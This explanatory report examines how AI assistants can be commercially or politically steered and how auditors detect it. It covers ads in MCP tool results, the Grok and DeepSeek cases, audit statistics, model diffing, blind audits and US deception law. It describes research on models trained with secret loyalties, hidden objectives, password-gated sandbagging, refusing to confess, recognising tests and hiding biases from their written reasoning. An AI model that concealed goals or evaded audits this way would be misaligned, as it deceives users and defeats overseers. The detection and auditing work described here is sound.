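An assistant's answers can also include advertising that its developer never sold. Many assistants search shops, book travel or look up prices through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools. The model writes its answer from the tool's results. If those results contain an ad, the user can tell only if the model includes the ad label in its answer.

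In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues searched public connection points for ads. Of the 101,363 they could open, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. They collected 6,499 ads from 226 servers. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination.

These ads stayed almost the same when the researchers repeated a question, but changed substantially when the topic changed or the user clearly intended to buy. A tool that left its ads unlabelled did so whatever the user wanted.

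The true number of tools with ads could be higher, because the researchers couldn't examine another 159,724 connection points that required a login, and they sent each tool only a few questions. They didn't count how often people use each tool, so 0.57% isn't the share of answers that contain advertising. They also didn't test what assistants do with the ads they receive.

OpenAI's rules offer only partial protection. The *Model Spec* requires a model to treat text from tools as information and ignore any commands in it, unless someone with authority has instructed otherwise. This should stop ChatGPT from obeying a tool's command to praise a pair of headphones. But a list of five headphones with the sponsor's pair at the top contains no command, and the model could recommend that pair in good faith even though nobody had steered the model itself.

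Sellers also write web pages and product descriptions to get assistants to recommend their products. They have good reason to. In an analysis of 973 online shops cited by Qiu and Mei, visitors sent by ordinary ChatGPT answers bought more often than visitors from paid social media ads. If an assistant keeps recommending one brand, the cause may be the pages it reads rather than its training or a payment to its developer.

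### Developers' rules on political answers

OpenAI doesn't allow political advertising in ChatGPT, according to its help page. Its *Ad policies* list political content among the categories that advertisers can't ordinarily use. Other ads also can't appear near political conversations.

The *Model Spec* bars a model from helping anyone manipulate the political views of a particular person or group. The model can write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities or a series of posts aimed at the economic worries of young British adults. If a 41-year-old father asks ChatGPT to change his mind about a candidate, it may give him general arguments but shouldn't tailor them to him.

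This rule may still allow the more effective method. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence made it much more persuasive than giving it information about the participant did. The *Model Spec* allows a long, factual argument for a general audience. OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit political campaigning and the mass production of political messages, but OpenAI can enforce them only if it notices the campaign.

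OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. It says its models should be objective by default. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave out more than OpenAI's usual limits do, the model should tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that check how well its models follow these rules. It reports improvement over time but says a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer policies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also published tests for political bias in their own models. These tests are useful because outsiders can dispute the questions and the scoring. However, they still depend on the developer's idea of a neutral answer, and a good score doesn't show what the developer rewarded in training.

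### Grok

The best-known political incidents involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without permission, and promised to publish its prompts from then on. By xAI's account, this was prompted steering. The way the behaviour started and stopped fits that explanation, since a company can change a prompt in minutes, while further training takes much longer.

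In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the language model, not the model itself. The change had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The instructions didn't mention Hitler, though, so a full explanation of the posts must also include how the model had learned to interpret them. Grok was also reading users' posts, which may have supplied part of the content.

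In a third case that month, which is harder to classify, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. The prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, so the behavior probably came from how the model had learned to reason about its identity. xAI changed the prompt to discourage the searches, but a new prompt can suppress a tendency that training produced, so a successful correction doesn't show what caused the behavior.

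In all of these cases, outsiders could see Grok's posts and some of its instructions, but they had to rely on xAI's account of what happened inside the company. None of xAI's explanations involves preference training for a political goal, but they don't rule it out, because they address particular incidents and not the overall political lean of xAI's models.

### Chinese models and the state

Chinese law requires developers of public chatbots to control political content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that encourages the overthrow of the state. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the problem, and the measures list further training of the model as one way to do this.

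DeepSeek's chatbot shows how a filter and training can work together. Users have seen the app start to answer a question about a sensitive subject, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, then replace the text with a refusal. The model evidently wrote the original text, so something outside the model must have removed it.

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, which lets people run them without the company's app, filter or system prompt. These copies still refuse some political questions or answer them with the Chinese government's position, so the behaviour must come from the weights. This is the clearest example of trained political steering in a widely used assistant, and outsiders could identify it only because DeepSeek had released the model.

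The weights don't show which stage of training was responsible. A model could learn official positions during pre-training, because censorship has removed other views from much of the Chinese web. Developers could also have used SFT or preference training to teach it the approved answers. The fixed wording of some refusals suggests deliberate fine-tuning but doesn't prove it.

Under OpenAI's rule on local laws, a model subject to the same kind of legal pressure would at least let users know that something was missing. Users get no such warning when a model presents a government's position as ordinary fact.

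### What outsiders could not have seen

For commercial steering, outsiders have nothing comparable to DeepSeek's published weights and an obvious list of sensitive topics. Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence helps to explain why this matters:

$$\text{influence} = P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here $x$ is the recommendation of a certain product, $u$ is the user's preferences and $c$ is the conversation. The first probability is with the company's commercial intervention $\pi$, and the second is without it. If the intervention took place in training, the second probability comes from a model trained in the same way without the sponsor, which the developer may never have made.

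Outsiders also don't see the reward, the instructions to raters, the preference pairs or the versions a company decided not to release. Narrow steering would be especially easy to miss. Williams and colleagues' model misbehaved only with the few users who rewarded it, and a sponsor might likewise care about only a few valuable questions, such as which mortgage or laptop to buy.

The lack of evidence is therefore a better reason to doubt some kinds of steering than others. An assistant whose recommendations followed changing bids would need to receive the products and bids, probably in its prompt, and hidden prompts often leak. A small, permanent preference for one company's headphones would need no such text, and it would look much like a preference that a model might pick up from thousands of enthusiastic reviews.

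## How can a test show that a model has been turned towards a product or a party?

To show that training has steered a model, a test has to compare how often the model favours a product or party with how often it would without that training. Anyone can attempt this by asking the model questions. Testers who also have the reward model, the training data or the weights can compare more precisely, but in blind trials they have still missed many of the aims researchers had hidden.

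### Tests that use only questions

A tester can describe two pairs of headphones, ask the model to choose one, then swap the brand names and ask again. A model that chooses by product details will pick the same description both times, while one that chooses by brand will pick the same name. The tester should also swap the order of the two products, because some models tend to choose whichever comes first.

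A model can prefer a brand or party even if nobody paid for that preference. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, cites an audit in which models chose well-known brands when two products had identical specifications. To find out whether a preference is unusual, a tester can put the same questions to other developers' models.

Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15% of theirs. This shows a preference but not its cause. The models didn't favour their developers' other products in the same way. Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other developers' models did. This kind of comparison can only reveal a preference that is specific to one developer's models.

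The wording of the question also matters. When Parikh asked models to name a running shoe brand, the most common answer was Nike, but it was Brooks when Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick. The two approaches gave different top answers in 26 of the 42 categories. A tester who changed the wording between two models could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of training.

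Short questions are also unlike most real requests. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu et al., 2026) presents a method that generates realistic questions from users with varied backgrounds. It then converts each free-form answer into a list of the model's top choices, so testers can compare preferences across subjects.

Comparing two versions of one model is usually more informative than comparing two developers' models, because the versions share more of their training. An outsider can do this by asking the same questions after every update. But an update may change many things at once, and it could benefit a brand without anyone intending it to.

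The tester can also compare the answers with an independent ranking, such as a consumer organisation's test results. This works well when one option is plainly worse, like the sponsored flight that cost twice as much in the tests by Wu and colleagues. In other cases, the result depends on what the ranking measures. If a tester used sales figures, the models in Parikh's test would look biased against market leaders such as Nike and Chrome, but a ranking by specialist reviewers might support the models' choices.

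The same swap works for politics. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used SFT to make Qwen models secretly serve one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme actions, but only if the users already held extreme views and the actions would help that politician. When testers knew this and wrote prompts to match, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 18% of its answers. With four other politicians' names in the same prompts, the rate was 4–8%. The comparison was needed because models without this training also sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

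### How many answers does a test need?

The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. With 5% significance, a test of two identical models gives a false alarm one time in 20. With 80% power, the test detects a real difference of the expected size four times in five. If the recommendation rate is $p_1$ for one model and $p_2$ for the other, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly

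$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The table applies the formula to the sponsor's headphones.

| What the training did | Rate before | Rate after | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rise on every headphones question | 20% | 25% | About 1,090 |
| Large rise on questions about long flights, and the tester asks only about those | 20% | 65% | About 15 |
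| The same large rise, but only 1% of the tester's headphones questions are about long flights | 20% | 20.45% | About 125,000 |

The last row shows the same change in the model as the second row, but 99% of the answers are unaffected by it. This dilution keeps the rise in the overall rate below half a percentage point, and the number of answers needed to detect it grows with the square of the dilution.

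A tester who suspects a narrow bias can do much better by dividing the questions into topics and testing each one separately. With 100 topics, the tester needs a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false-alarm risk near 5%. The formula then gives about 36 answers per topic, or 3,600 per model. But this works only if one of the topics matches the bias. If the model favours the sponsor only when a user mentions both flying and a budget above $150, a "travel" topic would still dilute the effect.

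The formula assumes that the answers are independent. A thousand answers to one question give a precise rate for that question but little evidence about others, so the tester should spread the answers over many questions and wordings. The formula is also only roughly accurate for samples as small as 15.

### Scoring matched answers with the reward model

A tester with access to the reward model can look for a bias before it appears in the language model's answers. The tester writes pairs of answers that are identical except for the brand, scores both with the reward model and averages the differences. Bharadwaj and colleagues used matched pairs this way to find biases in style, and Fulay and colleagues used them to find political ones.

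This takes far fewer examples. Suppose the sponsor's name adds 0.2 to the reward on average, and the difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5. At the same significance and power, the tester needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.5^2}{0.2^2} = 49$$

pairs. A tester who knows $\beta$ can also use the gap to predict how far training will raise the odds of the sponsor's answer.

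The tester should repeat the test with several unsponsored brands, because a reward model may favour a familiar name by accident. Access to the reward model may not be enough. If a separate program adds the sponsor's bonus afterwards, the reward model will score both answers equally, so the tester needs to see the complete reward calculation.

DPO has no separate reward model, but a tester who has both the trained model and the reference model can calculate the reward gap from the change in the odds. In the earlier example, where $\beta$ was 0.1 and brand A's share rose from 20% to 40%, the gap is about 0.1. But the tester couldn't tell from this figure that it combined a penalty of 0.1 for being less helpful with a bonus of 0.2 from the sponsor.

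If an AI model rated the training answers, a tester can check whether fine-tuning moved the trained model towards the brands that the rater recommends. Parikh did this for Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had GPT-4o rate the answers for preference training. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu recommended most before fine-tuning, DPO moved Tulu's choice towards GPT-4o's by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. The test is approximate because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers.

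### Searching the training data

A deliberate bias may be visible in the preference pairs. The tester can collect every pair in which only one answer recommends the sponsor and count how often that answer was chosen. About 200 such pairs are enough to distinguish a 60% rate from a 50% rate. The answers recommending the sponsor might deserve to win 60% of the time, so someone still has to read the pairs to judge whether those answers were better.

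A language model can do some of this reading. Lamerton and Roger mixed their politician's training examples into ordinary conversations and gave a random sample of 100 conversations from each mixture to Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. When these examples made up 12.5% of the mixture, they accounted for five of the seven conversations with the top rating. At 6.25% they accounted for three of five, and at 3.125% for one of three.

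Even one such find would justify a closer look, and Lamerton and Roger recommend this kind of monitoring as a main defence. But their planted examples encouraged extreme acts such as sabotage and political violence. A polite, accurate answer that recommends the sponsor's headphones would be much harder for the monitor to detect.

Training can also change a model's recommendations when the data contains almost nothing about the products. Parikh followed three open models through their stages of training, using the 26 categories where models named one brand and picked another. SFT mostly did not change the choice, but DPO then moved it 11 to 24 percentage points towards the brand that other models pick. Yet a search of 260,000 of the preference pairs used to train two of these models found only three chosen answers and one rejected answer that named that brand in response to a request for advice.

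Parikh suspects that the models learned a general taste from the AI judges and applied it to brands. The same training also changed other choices. When asked to choose a sauce, one of the models picked pesto 5% of the time before fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. But the same model's sampled brand choices changed during the later reinforcement learning rather than during DPO, so the evidence on timing isn't entirely consistent. Nobody had tried to promote these brands, and a tester who searched the data for their names would have missed the effect.

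A preference can pass from one model to another through text on unrelated subjects. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes their finding. One copy of a model receives a prompt that makes it prefer something, such as owls. A second copy, without the prompt, learns to reproduce the first copy's behaviour on text that has nothing to do with animals. It then tends to prefer owls too.

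The preference is passed on through small differences in the probabilities that the first copy gives to words. According to Talaei and colleagues, people, AI classifiers and content filters all failed to find it by examining the text. Harmless-looking data therefore does not prove that a model is harmless, and a tester also needs to know which models wrote or judged the data.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

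A tester who has the weights of both versions can read the probability of a recommendation instead of estimating it from a thousand answers. Parikh gave each open model a list of three brands, started its reply with "I'd pick" and read the probability of each brand coming next. The tester still has to try many questions, but each one gives an exact probability.

This requires the tester to suspect a particular brand or party already. Other methods look for whatever has changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two versions' next-word probabilities on ordinary text and ranks the words whose probability fine-tuning raised most often. These changes can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the text is about something else. If a headphone brand appeared near the top of the list, the tester would know to ask the model about that brand.

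*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two alternatives. One finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's weights most. The other averages the difference in internal activity between the original and fine-tuned models over the first few words of a text. Their published results can't show which works better, because the first was tested on catching individual inputs that triggered a hidden behaviour and the second on helping an AI agent describe what a model had learned.

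Talaei and colleagues developed a method that makes a hidden preference more visible. They first gave a small Llama model a preference for Fanta, using a form of subliminal learning rather than preference training. The model favoured Fanta when asked about drinks but seldom mentioned it otherwise. They then took the original model, froze its weights and attached a small set of adjustable values, called a cartridge, with about a thousandth as many parameters as the model. They trained the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary prompts to minimise

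$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{suspect}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{cartridge}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training the cartridge makes the original model behave as much like the suspect model as possible. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference, so it copies the most consistent one. A preference for Fanta shifts probabilities in the same direction on many prompts, while the other effects of fine-tuning are scattered and partly hide that preference. The original model with the cartridge therefore talks about Fanta more openly than the suspect model does.

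Two AI auditing agents then questioned the models without knowing what to look for. One agent, Petri, identified the preference for Fanta in 33% of sessions with the suspect model and in all sessions with the copy. The other agent's rate rose from 17% to 67%. For a model with a hidden preference for owls, Petri's rate rose from 37% to 70% and the other agent's from 13% to 30%. Copies with more adjustable parameters also learned to prefer Fanta, but Petri identified the preference in at most 47% of sessions with them.

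These results may overstate how well the method works. Talaei and colleagues attribute part of its success to a similarity between the cartridge and the way they had planted the preference. They also told Petri to look for preferences instead of its usual target, harmful behaviour. They report that the method can work in another family of models and after further training, but a bias from DPO on sales data might look different.

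A tester can also look for hidden behaviour by training the suspect model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that adjusting a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal such behaviour, even if the tester doesn't know what triggers it. The method has worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it thoroughly with other ways of auditing a model.

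Sometimes a test needs only the model's answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differed. It did about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team hides something in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in its training reward and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). Lamerton and Roger add that sparse autoencoders could recover the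 objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

Testing an audit on one hidden objective can't show how well auditing works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtle self-promotion, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about laws to regulate AI. They taught each behaviour with SFT, training some models on example conversations and others on invented documents about the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either KTO, a preference method, or further SFT.

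The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and reports from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
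| Conversation and a helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation and a helper model that sets up chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation and a helper model that writes passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Ordinary conversation often revealed self-promotion, which appeared in many answers, but was much less effective at revealing behaviours that appeared only on certain subjects. In one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, it exposed the behaviour in only one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features related to government and regulation, asked about those subjects and succeeded in eight attempts. With openings from the helper model, it succeeded in 15.

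On average, the tools that looked inside a model did worse than the helper models, partly because the agent misread good evidence or followed false leads. How the researchers had trained the model mattered at least as much as the tools. The agent succeeded on average 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and then SFT, and 22.2% of the time with the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then KTO. Preference training can therefore help to hide a behaviour as well as create it.

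Lamerton and Roger's models were harder still to expose. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met its conditions. Outside them the models behaved almost exactly as before, with an average KL divergence below 0.006 per word or word-piece. The researchers tried five ways of prompting the models, with 30 answers for each. The results depended on what the tester knew:

- A tester who knew only that a model might have a hidden aim, or a secret loyalty, detected nothing.
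- Knowing the conditions that triggered the loyalty, but not which politician it served, also led to no detections.
- A tester who knew the politician but not the conditions found the loyalty in up to 17% of answers, depending on the model and the way of prompting it.

If the true detection rate were 10%, a test of 30 answers would still produce zero detections about 4% of the time, so that result doesn't prove the rate is zero. But Petri's longer conversations also didn't distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones when the politician's name was unknown.

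A tester could try every plausible politician with every plausible condition, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 50 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the tester would need 20,000. Finding a hidden sponsor presents the same problem, although a list of a company's advertisers would shorten the search.

A test also has to avoid flagging models that have not been turned towards a product or a party. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute ran a blind audit of five fine-tuned models. Two of them showed some of their abilities only when a prompt contained a password. The other three had no hidden abilities but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. After 160 hours of prompting the models and using tools that read their internal activity, the auditors had classified only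 one model correctly. They had wrongly flagged all three models without hidden abilities and missed one of the two that had them.

After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, the auditors had classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than expected from guessing. Training on one correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved the models that had nothing hidden. The result shows how easily unusual behaviour can look like a hidden aim, but it is only indirect evidence about commercial bias, because hiding an ability differs from favouring a sponsor.

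### Detectors of generated advertising

Other tools examine one answer at a time for text that reads like advertising. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors on answers from AI search services. Other language models had written advertisements into nearly a third of the 44,727 answers in the dataset. The researchers tested the detectors on advertisements like those in the training data and on nine new sets that used different styles, different models or both. The table gives the results for four of the seven detectors.

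| Detector | Flagged answers that really contained an ad | Familiar ads found | Ads found in the hardest new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| BERT, labelling each word | 98.7% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 97.6% | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, a much lighter program | 88.3% | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The figures in the second column are for the familiar set, in which 31% of answers contained an ad. False alarms would be a bigger problem if ads were rarer. The best detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of answers without ads, so if only 1% of answers contained an ad, about 20% of its flags would be wrong. The random forest wrongly flagged about 5% of answers without ads, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

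These detectors look for advertising added to a finished answer, and Heineking and colleagues didn't test them on models fine-tuned to favour a brand. A single answer from such a model may be identical to an impartial one, in which case no detector could tell them apart.

An AI judge with a checklist has the same limitation. The checklist in *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) covers signs of commercial manipulation such as disguised product placement and recommending one product instead of several. Answer A about the headphones would show the second sign, but so would honest advice from a reviewer who thought one pair was clearly best.

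### Which political position is neutral?

A tester can check the price of a flight or measure a battery's life, but has no agreed measure of a neutral political answer. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages. They used 11 wordings of the instructions, partly because scores can change with the prompt.

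Each model's political position differed between languages. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse, social scores differed significantly in 53 of the 91 pairs of languages, and economic scores in 44. The smaller version's Turkish answers placed it on the authoritarian right, while most models' English answers placed them on the libertarian left. Larger models were generally further towards the libertarian left. A tester who compared a small model in Turkish with a large one in English could therefore find a wide political gap even if nobody had deliberately steered either model.

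Measuring a change in a model is more practical than measuring its distance from neutral. The tester puts the same questions, in the same language, to the model before and after training, and to a control model trained in the same way on other material. Even the balanced economics answers of Graham and colleagues moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right, so choosing the control material is also a political judgement. Testers can publish the questions and the control data so that others can challenge that judgement. They can then report that training moved a model towards a party's position without claiming that the original model was neutral.

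Even a careful comparison of weights can miss political steering. Gurgurov and colleagues shifted political answers in several languages by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran, without changing the weights or the prompt. A tester therefore has to test both the assistant that people use and the model file behind it.

### When a model recognises a test or hides its reasons

Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. A list of 500 questions about headphones, for example, is easy to distinguish from ordinary conversations. Using realistic questions and scattering them among other requests reduces this risk. A developer who knows the test can also train a model to pass it, so a clean result is stronger evidence if the questions were secret.

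Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it sometimes helps to show a bias, as it did with the courtroom prosecutor trained by Wei and colleagues. But a model can favour a sponsor without reasoning about the sponsor. Taylor and colleagues point out that when developers train a behaviour into a model directly, its written reasoning may contain no trace of it. If preference training has made a model more likely to choose a brand, the model may just give sensible reasons for choosing it.

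Confessions aren't reliable either. The models in AuditBench rarely admitted to their hidden behaviour after being trained not to confess. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

A tester can check a stated reason by changing the facts. If the model recommends the sponsor's headphones, citing their 30-hour battery, the tester can ask again with the sponsor's battery life reduced to 15 hours and the rival's raised to 30. If the model still recommends the sponsor's headphones but now cites their noise cancelling, battery life probably wasn't the reason. Repeating this with several other brands would show whether the model changes its reasons for every product or only for the sponsor's.

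## Which records, audits and laws would bring such training to light?

### Which steering is acceptable?

Few people would object to a shop's assistant recommending the shop's headphones, or to a partisan chatbot that someone has chosen to use, but most would object to a general adviser that its developer had secretly trained to favour a sponsor. The difference might be whether the user knows about the steering, whether the advice serves the user, or who directs the model. The table applies these criteria to five cases.

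| Case | Does the user know? | Does it serve the user? | Who directs the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's assistant recommends the shop's headphones | Yes, from the setting | Often | The shop |
| A user picks a chatbot that argues for one party | Yes | It does what the user wanted | The party, by the user's choice |
| A general adviser recommends a secret sponsor's headphones, which happen to be the best | No | Yes, this time | A company the user doesn't know about |
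| An assistant openly promotes payday loans to someone in debt | Yes | No | The lender |
| A developer secretly trains its assistant to sell its own subscription | No | Sometimes | The developer |

Disclosure is a good test for most of these cases. It fails for the payday loans, because telling someone in debt that a lender paid for the advice doesn't make the loan any cheaper. Accurate labels can also have little effect. In the Princeton bookshop, most readers chose a sponsored book despite the labels.

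Judging the training by whether it serves the user's interest explains what is wrong with the loans, but it would allow the secret sponsorship as long as the sponsor made the best headphones. If a rival then brought out a better pair, the training would still bias the model toward the sponsor, and the user would have no reason to be on guard. The test is harder to apply in politics, because people disagree about what serves a voter.

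Knowing who directs a model reveals little by itself about whether the model misleads users. Developers direct every assistant through their choice of raters and rewards. A developer that secretly trained its assistant to sell subscriptions would mislead users in much the same way as a hidden sponsor, even with no outsider involved.

Disclosure works best as the main criterion for judging such training, but the user's interest should set a limit where the advice could do serious damage. The developer should disclose who directs the model and what the training rewarded. One practical test is whether users would be surprised to learn this. Shoppers expect a shop's assistant to promote the shop's goods, but someone asking a general assistant about headphones doesn't expect it to have been rewarded in training for recommending one brand.

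The case for disclosure is less clear when a model's lean is accidental, because the developer had no aim to disclose. But a developer that has measured the lean and keeps quiet about it has still chosen not to disclose it.

### What an overseer would need to see

Testing a finished model can show that it favours a brand, but it seldom shows why. A regulator, auditor or court could learn much more from the developer's records, though a developer with something to hide could get around each of these records.

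| Record | What it could reveal | What it would cost | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for raters and AI judges | An instruction to favour a brand, party or news source | Little, since the documents already exist | Keep the guidelines neutral and hire sympathetic raters |
| Reward terms and their weights | A bonus for sales, clicks or a named product | Little to write down, but it may expose trade secrets | Choose training questions on which the sponsor wins honestly |
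| Sources of the preference data | Who made the choices, how the developer recruited them and which models wrote or judged the answers | Work to protect the privacy of raters and users | Buy finished pairs from a contractor that keeps no details |
| A log of changes between versions | When a lean began, and why one version beat another | Storage for old models and rejected candidates | Record a different reason for the decision |
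| Contracts and internal revenue targets | Who gains if the answers change | Loss of commercial secrecy | Pay a flat fee that mentions no answers |
| Protected routes for staff to report | Decisions that nobody wrote down | Time spent on mistaken or malicious reports | Divide the work so that few people see all of it |

An overseer would probably learn the most for the least effort from the reward terms. An auditor who only compares the models before and after training can miss a small bonus for favoring a sponsor, but someone with the full reward calculation would see it.

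Auditors could also ask the developer to repeat the training without the bonus, then compare the two models to measure the bonus's effect. For a model like InstructGPT, the repeat would have needed little computation compared with pre-training. It would need more for a developer that spends a larger share of its computation on the stages after pre-training.

A developer can also steer a model by choosing which trained candidate to release, which a record of the reward would not show. Suppose a developer trains two equally helpful candidates for every update and releases the one that recommends the sponsor more often. If their recommendation rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the higher rate will on average be $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, points above the mean. If each update builds on the last and these gains persist, twelve updates raise the rate from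 20% to nearly 27%. The sponsor appears nowhere in the reward, so only a log that includes the rejected candidates and their test results could show the pattern.

Contracts would help establish a motive, but an overseer who searched them only for payments per click could miss important arrangements. Qiu and Mei expect influence that never names a product to need other forms of payment. A trade association might pay a retainer for a topic, and a large company might pay for a long-term rise in its reputation, measured by surveys. A developer promoting its own products needs no contract, so the list includes internal targets.

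Someone could still alter records or leave them out. To make changes detectable, a developer could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each reward file and dataset on the day of training. An auditor could then check that the files hadn't changed since, but not that the developer had handed over every file. Staff reports are most useful for finding missing records, because an engineer who remembers a second reward script can tell the auditor to ask for it.

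### Deception law in the United States

American law already applies to some hidden steering. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". As Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, asks whether a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, meaning one that would affect a decision.

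Secret sponsorship by a headphones maker seems to fit this test well. Every sentence in the recommendation could be true, but the assistant would have left out the payment, which most buyers would want to know about. The company's position would be even weaker if it had promised independent answers.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) sets out how the agency might apply the law to AI. The FTC argues that companies have led people to expect systems that pursue the user's goals as accurately as the technology allows, so a company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal may deceive its users. Honest errors, including the false statements known as hallucinations, don't count as deception, but a company can break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur.

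The FTC's main concern is ideology. One of its examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". But the FTC's reasoning about undisclosed goals applies equally to goals that serve a sponsor. Arnold & Porter add that the reasoning could also apply to a business that fine-tunes another company's model, even if the business has little control over the underlying model.

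Companies can avoid liability by telling people what the model is for. A sentence buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing contradicts, may not be enough. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* describes the standard as repeated, clear and conspicuous disclosure. The FTC's standard is therefore close to the surprise test, because it depends on the gap between the model's aim and what its users expect.

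The FTC's proposed policy statement has limited force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue. Public comment closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reports that the FTC has given no date for a final version.

PYMNTS also identifies a larger problem, which is that the FTC has no test to distinguish deliberate steering from an honest mistake. Questioning the model more carefully won't provide one. In experiments by Fulay and colleagues, reward models trained only to prefer true statements still leaned left, and from outside such a lean might look just like a deliberate one. Proof of intent would have to come from rater guidelines, reward terms, staff messages or a witness. The proposal doesn't require anyone to keep these records.

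Enforcement may concentrate on companies that have made explicit promises. According to DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the FTC has moved away from legal theories that might burden AI development. For example, it set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr, but it still pursues false claims about AI products. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* likewise describes the proposal as concerned with what companies promise about their chatbots rather than with every answer. This gives companies a reason to avoid such promises. OpenAI has promised that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, so it would be easier to prosecute than a rival that had said nothing about training.

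### Neutrality in federal purchases

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them.

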